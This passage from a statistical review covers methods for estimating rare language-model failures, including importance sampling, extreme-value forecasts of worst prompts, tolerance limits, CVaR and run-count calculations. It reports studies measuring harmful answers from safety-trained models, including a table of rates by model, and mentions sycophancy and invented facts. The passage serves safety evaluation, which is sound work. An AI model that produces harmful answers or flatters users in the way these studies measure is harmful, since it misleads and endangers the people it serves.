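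A poor proposal can do worse than direct sampling without any sign of a problem. Suppose the proposal gives kind B half the time but kind A only once in 100,000 answers. The weights are then 0.0002 for B and 90 for A. In 99% of tests with 1,000 answers, A never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, ten times too low. The standard error from those answers is only about 3% of the estimate, so the result looks precise. In the other 1% of tests, one answer of kind A pushes the estimate up to about 0.09, 90 times too high, which is why the estimates still average out to the true rate.

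A common protection, which Kim and colleagues use, is to mix the original distribution $P$ into the proposal. If a share $\lambda$ of the draws comes from $P$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. This limits the damage from a failure that the proposal neglects, but does little to help find it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight of A in the bad example is at most 10, but A still appears in only about 9% of tests.

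### Rare inputs and rare answers

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual prompt or because it samples an unusual answer to an ordinary one. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, its failure rate is the average of $q(x)$ over prompts. Methods for measuring this rate differ in which of the two causes they address.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). They always took the model's most likely next token, so a rare output could come only from a rare prompt. Because their models were small, they could measure the true rates by running about four billion prompts. These rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well different methods could estimate the rates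 with only 65,536 calls to the model. Direct sampling with that many calls would find less than one case on average, even at the highest rate. Importance sampling over prompts performed best, ahead of methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute.

Importance sampling still has trouble with the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that it often finds no prompt that triggers the target and so returns an estimate of zero, while the best activation method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the event into stages, since a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine successive one-in-ten chances. Their method was more accurate than the activation method in two of three small models and about equal in the third. But when they penalised underestimates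 much more heavily than overestimates, the activation method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

### Estimating the tail of a model's answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to rare answers. They first showed that such answers exist by putting 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They recorded the single answer that each model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request:

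| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably includes some scoring errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. But the true rates for many requests are clearly above zero, and a test with one answer per request cannot measure them.

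Angell and colleagues made the proposal by altering each model's internal activations to make it less safe. The weight of an answer is the product, over all its tokens, of the ratio between the probabilities that the original and altered versions assign to the token. This product can become extreme. If the two probabilities differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight is about 17,000 or 1/17,000. They therefore kept the proposal close to the original by blending the two versions' token probabilities. They also used the altered version for only part of each answer, because every token generated by the original contributes a ratio of exactly 1. They chose the amount of alteration and blending for each model on a tenth of the requests, looking for the settings that gave the least variable estimates.

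The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000, whereas directly sampling 500 answers would usually find no failures. The method also worked for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and invented facts, and it reduced the number of answers needed most when these were rarest.

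This is good evidence for rates around one in a thousand, but the reference values are too noisy to test the method at much lower rates. One failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Among requests with a true rate of one in 100,000, only about a tenth would show any failure in 10,000 answers, and their reference values would be at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

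The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. In one example, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. Estimating the failure rate across users therefore requires sampling prompts as well as answers. The method also involves altering the model, which requires access to its weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

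Two other methods reduce the number of answers needed. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one problem, the fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b. A proposal distribution that learned to favour such values needed up to 156 times fewer answers, but less than 4 times fewer in one case where failures were less concentrated. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri created intermediate models between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant, measured how often these models complied with harmful requests, and extended the trend to Qwen 3 4B. This matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and also did better than importance sampling. However, they tested whether the method could identify the prompts that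 produce at least one failure in 100,000 answers, which is better evidence that it ranks prompts correctly than that its estimated rates are accurate.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer who has tested a thousand prompts may want to know how the model will behave on the worst of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the probability that the model fails on each test prompt $x$, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*, $q(x)$. This probability is informative even when the model never fails in the test, since a prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

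The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem resembles the central limit theorem for averages. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into any distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit when the draws come from a bell curve or from a distribution with an exponential tail. A Gumbel variable with location $\mu$ and scale $s$ exceeds a high value $\psi$ with probability

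$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}.$$

The logarithm of this probability is a straight line in $\psi$. If prompts follow the same pattern, a line through the highest observed scores can predict the scores of rarer prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $q$ of each of $m$ test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
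3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of prompts above the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$.
4. Fit a line $\log S = a\psi + b$ to these ten points by least squares.
5. Find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Extending the line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

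| Share of prompts | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability exceeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.82 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

The score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. No tested prompt is likely to produce a failure in a single answer, but the worst of a million prompts is forecast to do so about once in 15 tries. From the same curve, Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, $1 - \prod_i (1 - q(x_i))$.

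To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous topics and used a few hundred prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

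Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model but does not count other wordings of the same content. A smaller experiment sampled real answers and scored them by keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude on topics for which none of 100 initial prompts had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. All the experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, but real users change their behaviour over time.

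### Where the straight line fails

Extreme-value theory does not guarantee that the line is straight at the sample sizes testers use. Jones and colleagues justify their choice of the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training. The evidence that this choice works is mostly empirical.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from fitting only ten points, which remains even when the tail is straight. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when later prompts include a dangerous kind that is too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is always too low. For example, if one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99%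 chance of missing it, but a million later prompts would contain about ten.

They found large errors on real chatbot users' prompts that a data set had marked as toxic. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

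They change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that represents later use, make the forecast from the small set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. This can make the model less safe, since it can correct an underestimate by becoming as unsafe as its worst prompts suggest, or an overestimate by failing more. In one experiment without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

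In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced it by a factor of less than 6, though both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same large amount. In the second test, a small agent learned by reinforcement to cross a grid while avoiding traps. This training reduced the error there by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent only to perform well. Applying a fixed correction to the forecasts, learned from the training examples, raised these factors to 52 for this training and 26 for performance training.

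Schwarzer and Niekum designed both tasks so that the original forecast would be too low, which left plenty of room for improvement. On the toxic prompts, they used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, or the typical error by about 1.8, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, and they tested it on new examples of the kinds it had trained on. Training also requires a large set of scored prompts, so the method saves effort only if the developer later makes many forecasts from small tests.

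### Measurement error in a comparison of runs

All these methods measure the failure rate of a single trained model, not of the training recipe. The exact interval can also bound the share of bad runs, but only if it is computed from counts of runs instead of prompts.

When an investigator applies one of these methods to every run, the method's errors become evaluation noise. Suppose 20 runs all fail on one prompt in 10,000, and each receives 10,000 fresh prompts. About seven runs would show no failures, while the worst would usually show three or more. Someone who treated these measured rates as the true rates would wrongly conclude that the recipe sometimes produces a much worse model. With a million prompts per run, the standard deviation of the noise would fall to a tenth of the true rate.

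Forecasts add larger errors. Jones and colleagues report an average error of more than one order of magnitude for a forecast of the worst prompt, so one forecast per arm could not reliably detect an intervention that makes the worst failures ten times rarer. Averaging over more runs would reduce errors that are independent between runs, but some errors recur in every run of an arm. For example, an intervention may straighten the tail of the scores, as the training of Schwarzer and Niekum does by design. If the forecasts are too low for the untreated runs but accurate for the treated ones, the intervention will look less effective than it is.

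Importance sampling has a similar weakness, because a proposal that suits one run may miss the failures of another. Chang and colleagues found that two runs of a recipe can fail on different prompts. An intervention could also remove the kind of failure that the proposal produces and leave the others in place. The estimated rate would then fall almost to zero in every treated run, and the agreement between runs would make the error harder to notice. An investigator can guard against this by building a new proposal for each run and by checking some runs in each arm with direct sampling, at least for failures common enough to appear.

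## How can the worst runs be characterised from a limited sample of runs?

The measured failure rates of $n$ runs are a sample from the distribution $F$. Ten or twenty runs show fairly well what a typical run does, but few or none come from the tail. An investigator can use the worst observed runs directly, which requires many runs, or fit a curve to all the runs and extrapolate. Fitting a curve requires fewer runs, but a small sample can't show whether the curve has the right shape.

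### How far the worst run reaches into the tail

Suppose the runs are independent and $F$ is continuous. Each run then has probability $q$ of a failure rate no higher than the $q$-quantile, and all $n$ runs stay below it with probability $q^n$. The worst run therefore lies beyond the $q$-quantile with probability

$$1 - q^n.$$

If higher scores are worse, the worst of $n$ independent runs reaches the $q$-quantile with probability at least $1 - q^n$. For this probability to be at least 95%, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln q$, which means 59 runs for the 95th percentile and 299 for the 99th. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, call this Wilks' formula. The German nuclear safety institute introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

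| Runs | Chance that the worst run is beyond the 95th percentile | Chance that it is beyond the 99th percentile | Largest share of bad runs compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 5% |
| 299 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1% |

The last column applies when an investigator has fixed a threshold for bad runs in advance and finds no run above it. It uses the calculation behind the rule of three, with runs instead of prompts, and solves $(1-\beta)^n = 0.05$ for the share of bad runs $\beta$. Twenty clean runs are still consistent with a bad-run share of up to about 14%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit for 50 training seeds. Where no seed reached a certain stage of the task, it gives a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1% for the chance that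 a new seed would do so. The one-sided upper limit for 50 seeds is slightly lower, at 5.8%.

The same reasoning applies to a sample that contains bad results. In Feng and colleagues' main Countdown experiment, the model from the worst of 20 runs admitted 25.7% of its failures. With 95% confidence, at most 14% of further runs would score lower on the same test.

Statisticians call such a figure a tolerance limit. It is a safe upper limit for a percentile but a poor estimate of one. The worst of 59 runs has an even chance of exceeding the 98.8th percentile, so it usually overstates the 95th. It also varies a lot between samples. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated a sample of 59 whose maximum was about 45, then drew 1,000 more samples of the same size, and the maximum exceeded 45 in 234 of them. Before either sample is drawn, the chance that the second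 will have a higher maximum than the first is exactly one half. A developer who has trained 59 runs has therefore not found the worst model that the recipe can produce.

Using the second-worst run as the limit makes it less erratic, but raises the number of runs needed to 93 for the 95th percentile and 473 for the 99th. With 80 runs, the investigator still has to use the worst one, which gives 98% confidence instead of 95%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) explains that the limits are often more extreme than necessary because they jump from one observed value to the next.

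Most experiments use far fewer than 59 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learning algorithm, DQN, that did very badly on a simple navigation task in about 5% of runs. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In the paper's example, all ten runs were good, and four kinds of confidence interval calculated from them lay entirely above the true mean. A fifth kind, which assumes very little about the distribution, contained the true mean, but it was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for a less cautious method.

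### The average of the worst runs

A percentile marks where the tail begins but does not show how bad the runs beyond it are. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, does. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean failure rate of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[\max(p - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

If $F$ is continuous, the minimum is at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, and the formula gives the average beyond it. The formula also works when many runs share the same failure rate. In recipe B, where 1% of runs fail on 10% of prompts and the rest never fail, the 95th percentile is zero and the worst 5% of runs have a mean failure rate of 2%.

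Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed CVaR across runs as one of several measures of reliability. Their scores were rewards, so they averaged the lowest scores instead of the highest failure rates. They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC was better on every measure of reliability during training, including the average of its worst runs.

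Chan and colleagues also analysed four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with only five runs per game. The worst 5% of five runs is a quarter of a run, so the formula returns the worst run. Averaging the algorithms' rankings over 60 games can still show which algorithm tends to have better worst runs, but not how bad the worst 5% would be on any one game.

Small samples make the estimate unstable. The usual estimator replaces the expectation in the formula with an average over the observed runs. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that this estimator is biased but converges to the true value as the sample grows. For failure rates the bias is downward, because $t$ is chosen to minimise the formula's value on the observed runs. With 20 runs of recipe B and $\alpha = 5\%$, the estimate is the failure rate of the single worst run. The true value is 2%, but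 the estimate is zero in 82% of experiments and 10% in the other 18%.

Averaging all runs above a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the investigator records zero when no run exceeds the threshold, a result in *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) implies that the estimate will be too low on average, by a proportion equal to the probability that no run exceeds the threshold. With 20 runs, each with a 5% chance of exceeding it, the shortfall is 36%.

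This instability also affects comparisons between recipes. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that, when losses can be extremely large, changing one observation can reverse which of two options has the lower estimated CVaR. Failure rates can't exceed 1, which limits how far one run can move the estimate, but an estimate based on one run can still change when that run does. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) replaces the sample average with a curve from extreme-value theory, fitted to the observations above a threshold. This worked considerably better on some heavy-tailed data, but 20 runs leave too few observations above any useful threshold to fit the curve.

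A reported CVaR may also describe rare bad episodes rather than rare bad runs. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 runs per configuration but calculated CVaR over 1,000 test episodes of the trained models. They measured differences between runs with a version of the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With 25 runs, the six worst could become arbitrarily bad without changing the ordinary interquartile range. The interquartile mean, which some reinforcement learning researchers recommend for small samples, also discards the worst quarter of runs.

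### Why the bootstrap stops at the worst observed run

The *bootstrap* is a common way to obtain a confidence interval without assuming a shape for the distribution. The investigator draws $n$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed ones, so some runs repeat and others are left out. The investigator repeats this several thousand times, calculates the statistic on each resample, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

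The bootstrap often works for a mean but fails for the tail, because no resample can contain a run worse than the worst one observed. If 20 runs include no bad ones, neither does any resample, and the bootstrap interval for the share of bad runs is 0% to 0%. The exact method gives an upper limit of 14% for the same data. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* avoids this problem by using the bootstrap for means over its 50 seeds but a different interval for the share of seeds that succeeded.

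The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for the maximum even with many runs. A resample includes the worst observed run with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, which is 64% for 20 runs and approaches 63% as $n$ grows. The bootstrap distribution of the maximum therefore puts almost two thirds of its probability on one value, while the true distribution is continuous. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) gives the sample maximum as a standard case in which the ordinary bootstrap does not converge to the right distribution.

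Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, prove that the bootstrap can give valid intervals for high percentiles and tail probabilities. This is compatible with the result for the maximum because they study methods that infer the shape of the tail from many of the largest observations. Their theorem describes what happens as samples grow large. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with fewer than about eight runs and can be inaccurate for extreme percentiles even with more runs.

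### Fitting a distribution to the runs

A fitted distribution can extend beyond the worst observed run. It can also separate real differences between runs from evaluation noise. The *beta-binomial* model assumes that true failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Testing each run on $m$ fresh prompts then gives a binomial number of failures $x_i$:

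$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_i).$$

The mean failure rate is $\mu = a/(a+b)$ and the between-run variance is $\sigma_b^2 = \mu(1-\mu)/(a+b+1)$. If $s^2$ is the variance of the measured rates and $\hat\mu$ their mean, the investigator can estimate the between-run variance by subtracting the noise:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{m}\right).$$

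If every run answers the same prompts, subtracting the binomial variance removes too much, because some prompts are hard for all runs and so add little to the differences between runs. Jordan derived a noise variance of about $e/2m$ for two-class image classifiers with error rate $e$, roughly half the binomial value when errors are rare, and confirmed it on 511 classification tasks. Jordan's prompt-by-prompt correction is therefore better when runs share prompts.

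The alternative *logit-normal* model puts a bell curve on the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale stretches the range near zero, so that 0.1% and 1% are about as far apart as 1% and 9%. The model is

$$\text{logit}(p_i) \sim \text{Normal}(\theta, \tau^2), \qquad x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_i).$$

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compared the beta-binomial and logit-normal models for analysing repeated answers to test questions. The data have the same structure as here, with questions in place of runs. Although the simulated data followed a beta-binomial distribution, the logit-normal model was just as accurate for means between 0.1 and 0.9. The beta-binomial model also produced at least 120 times as many warnings of numerical problems.

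This comparison concerned the mean, though, and Pilditch's default settings do not suit rare failures. They centre the prior expectation on a failure rate of 50% and, for numerical stability, keep every rate at or above 0.25%. Anyone who uses the model for a recipe whose runs fail on one prompt in 10,000 has to change both.

### Two fits to the same ten runs

Suppose ten runs each receive 1,000 fresh prompts and fail on 1, 3, 6, 8, 13, 15, 21, 27, 40 and 66 of them. The mean failure rate is 2.0% and the standard deviation of the measured rates is 2.01 percentage points. Subtracting the variance due to prompt sampling leaves a between-run standard deviation of 1.96 points. A beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation has $a = 1$ and $b = 49$, and the matching logit-normal distribution has $\theta = -4.25$ and $\tau = 0.87$.

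| | Beta | Logit-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 99th percentile | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 99.9th percentile | 13.1% | 17.3% |
| Share of runs above 15% | 0.03% | 0.19% |

The beta and logit-normal models have similar 99th percentiles, but they diverge further into the tail, where the logit-normal model predicts more than five times as many runs above 15% as the beta model. Ten runs are too few to tell which is right. At the 99th percentile, the choice of model matters less than which runs happened to be sampled. Without the worst run, the beta model's 99th percentile would be only about 5.6%.

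A bell curve on the original scale would be a worse choice because failure rates are usually skewed. Blatman and colleagues simulated skewed data with a true 5% chance of exceeding a limit, then estimated that chance from samples of ten by assuming a bell curve. The estimate was too low in 68% of samples. A standard correction for small samples reduced this to 17%, but with samples of 30 the corrected estimate was too low 25% of the time. The extra data made the estimates more precise but didn't remove the error caused by assuming a bell curve.

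Blatman and colleagues also tested inequalities that avoid assuming a particular curve. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a value at least $t$ above the mean is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{t^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the ten runs, this puts the 99th percentile at no more than 21.5%. A tighter version assumes that the distribution has a single peak. It replaces $t^2/\sigma^2$ with $\frac{9}{4}t^2/\sigma^2$, which lowers the limit to 15.0%. Both limits treat the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact. In the simulations with samples of ten, the tighter version still underestimated the risk 16% of the time. Using the bootstrap to allow for error in the two estimates reduced this to 7%.

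An investigator with many runs but few prompts for each can also estimate the distribution without choosing a curve or relying on an inequality. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) recounts that the psychologist Frederic Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s for students who each answer a short test. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that $t$ answers per student are enough to estimate the first $t$ moments of the distribution (its mean, variance, skewness and so on). Safety experiments usually have the opposite, with thousands of prompts and a handful of runs.

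### Why the worst measured rate is too high

The run with the highest measured failure rate is usually both worse than average and unlucky in its test prompts. Its measured rate therefore tends to overstate its true rate, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose true failure rates follow the beta distribution just fitted, and an investigator tests 20 runs on 100 prompts each. On average, the highest measured rate is 8.2%, but the run that produced it has a true rate of 6.1%. The highest true rate among the 20 runs averages 7.0%, which is above 6.1% because the run with the highest measured rate is often not the worst run.

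Selecting the best run has the same effect in the other direction, which is why the top runs among Jordan's image classifiers lost most of their lead on new images. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that the scores of winning models on leaderboards are also inflated. Its correction uses resamples smaller than the original test. This reduced the inflation, but models with nearly equal scores remained hard to rank.

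*Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each measured rate towards the mean of all runs. In the beta-binomial model, the best estimate of a run's true rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{x_i + a}{m + a + b} = \frac{m}{m+a+b}\cdot\frac{x_i}{m} + \frac{a+b}{m+a+b}\cdot\mu.$$

With $m = 100$ and $a + b = 50$, the run's own result gets two thirds of the weight and the mean gets one third. Shrinkage then lowers a measured rate of 8.2% to 6.1%, which matches the average true rate of the selected run. With 1,000 prompts, the run's own result gets 95% of the weight. Shrinkage matters most when tests are short or runs are very similar.

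*Meta-analysis with a single study* tested the same idea on 18,368 simulated clinical trials. Among trials with statistically significant results, the raw estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average. With shrinkage, they understated it by 0.01, and the share of intervals containing the true effect rose from 90% to 95%.

A related method does not require a model of the true rates. If $z$ is a measurement with normally distributed error of variance 1, and $f(z)$ is the density of all such measurements, the expected true value is

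$$z + \frac{d}{dz}\ln f(z).$$

At the high end of the distribution, measurements become rarer as $z$ increases, so the second term is negative and pulls the estimate down. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse in genetic association studies* describes using this correction with measurements from across the whole genome. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the slope of the density at its outer edge, where the correction is needed.

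Shrinkage gives the right figure for a particular run, but the shrunken rates understate the upper tail of the recipe's distribution because they are less spread out than the true rates. In the example with 20 runs, the highest shrunken rate averages 6.1%, while the highest true rate averages 7.0%. An investigator who wants a percentile of $F$ should therefore take it from the fitted distribution, not from the shrunken rates.

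### When the runs form two clusters

Failure rates need not follow a smooth curve across runs. The hallucination detectors of Choi and colleagues, for example, mostly either worked well or collapsed. A distribution with two clusters can match the mean and standard deviation of the ten-run example and still have almost any tail. If 2% of runs fail on 15.7% of prompts and the rest on 1.7%, the 99th percentile is 15.7%, which exceeds the 15.0% limit that assumed a single peak. If 0.9% of runs fail on 22.6% of prompts and the rest on 1.8%, the 99th percentile is only 1.8%, even though the bad runs are worse.

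In the earlier example where 10% of runs had a failure rate of 0.57 and the rest 0.27, a bell curve with the right mean and variance badly understated the share of bad runs. A beta distribution does little better, since it puts only about 2% of runs above 0.5.

Beta distributions can have two peaks, but only at 0 and 1. This shape suits some data on success rates across questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found that a model tended to solve a given problem either nearly always or almost never. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found the same pattern, more strongly in better models. But a cluster of bad runs that fail on 10% or 57% of prompts needs a different statistical model.

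Shrinkage with a smooth model also makes bad runs look better than they are. Suppose 95% of runs fail on 1% of prompts, the other 5% fail on 20%, and a bad run fails on 4 of 20 test prompts. A beta-binomial model with the correct mean and variance shrinks its estimated rate from 20% to 14%. A model with two clusters leaves the estimate at 20%, because a good run would hardly ever fail four times.

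Such a *mixture model* has three parameters: the failure rate in each cluster and the share of runs in the bad one. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains that three observations per unit are enough to determine them but two are not, because with two, different values predict exactly the same data. Any realistic safety test has far more than three prompts per run, so the number of runs limits the estimates. If the sample contains no bad runs, there is no data for estimating the bad cluster's failure rate.

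Wilks' formula remains valid when runs form clusters, because clustering can only raise the chance that the worst run is at or beyond a given percentile. The worst of 59 runs is therefore still a valid upper limit for the 95th percentile, but it may be far from the percentile itself. With recipe B, 59 runs include a bad one 45% of the time, and the limit is then 10% although the 95th percentile is zero. When the clusters are clearly separated, counting the runs in each is more informative. Two bad runs in 20 give an estimated share of bad runs of 10%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.2% to 31.7%. Testing those 20 models on more prompts would not narrow the interval.

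## How many runs does it take to detect an effect on the average?

The simplest way to compare two arms is by their mean scores. This comparison can miss a change in the tail, but a short formula gives the number of runs it needs and shows when more testing can replace more training runs.

### From variance to a number of runs

The measured score of run $i$ has three parts:

$$y_i = \mu + a_i + e_i.$$

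Here $\mu$ is the mean over all possible runs of the recipe, $a_i$ is the gap between this run's true score and that mean, and $e_i$ is the evaluation noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be the between-run variance and $v$ the variance of $e_i$. If every run gets fresh prompts, the mean of $n$ runs has variance $(\sigma^2+v)/n$. The difference between two such means has twice that variance, so its standard error is

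$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2+v)}{n}}.$$

A test at significance level $\alpha$ finds a difference if the two means are more than $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors apart, where $z_q$ is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $q$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. If the intervention has a true effect $\Delta$, the measured difference varies around $\Delta$. For it to pass the cut-off with probability $1-\beta$, which is the power, $\Delta$ must lie $z_\beta$ standard errors beyond the cut-off. This means that $\Delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\text{SE}$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per arm:

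$$n = \frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%, so at the 5% level $n$ is about $16(\sigma^2+v)/\Delta^2$ for 80% power and $21(\sigma^2+v)/\Delta^2$ for 90%. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. If the intervention changes the variance as well as the mean, the sum of the two arms' variances replaces $2(\sigma^2+v)$ in the formula for $n$.

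The standard deviations that Feng and colleagues measured across their runs show what this means for unsafe behaviour. The table gives the runs per arm for 80% power, assuming that the intervention leaves the standard deviation unchanged:

| Behaviour | Standard deviation (points) | Effect of 5 points | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Countdown problems, Qwen 1.5B | 4.7 | 14 | under 5 | under 5 |
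| Admitting failure, Qwen 1.5B | 18.5 | 215 | 54 | 14 |
| Admitting failure, OLMo-2 1B | 25.5 | 409 | 103 | 26 |
| Admitting failure on shortest paths, Qwen 1.5B | 34.9 | 765 | 192 | 48 |

With five runs per arm, an experimenter would probably detect a ten-point change in how many problems the models solve, but would usually miss a twenty-point change in how often they admit failure.

### What a larger test set can change

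A larger test set lowers only $v$, so as the number of prompts grows, the required number of runs falls towards $2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2/\Delta^2$ but not below it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the evaluation noise of a single trained model into two parts. With $m$ independent questions and $K$ sampled answers to each,

$$v = \frac{1}{m}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{w}{K}\right),$$

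where $x$ is the model's expected score on a question and $w$ is the average variance of its answers to one question. If answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $w$ is 1/6. A second answer to each question then cuts $v$ by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. More questions shrink both parts. The formula has no term for the training seed, because Miller compares models that already exist.

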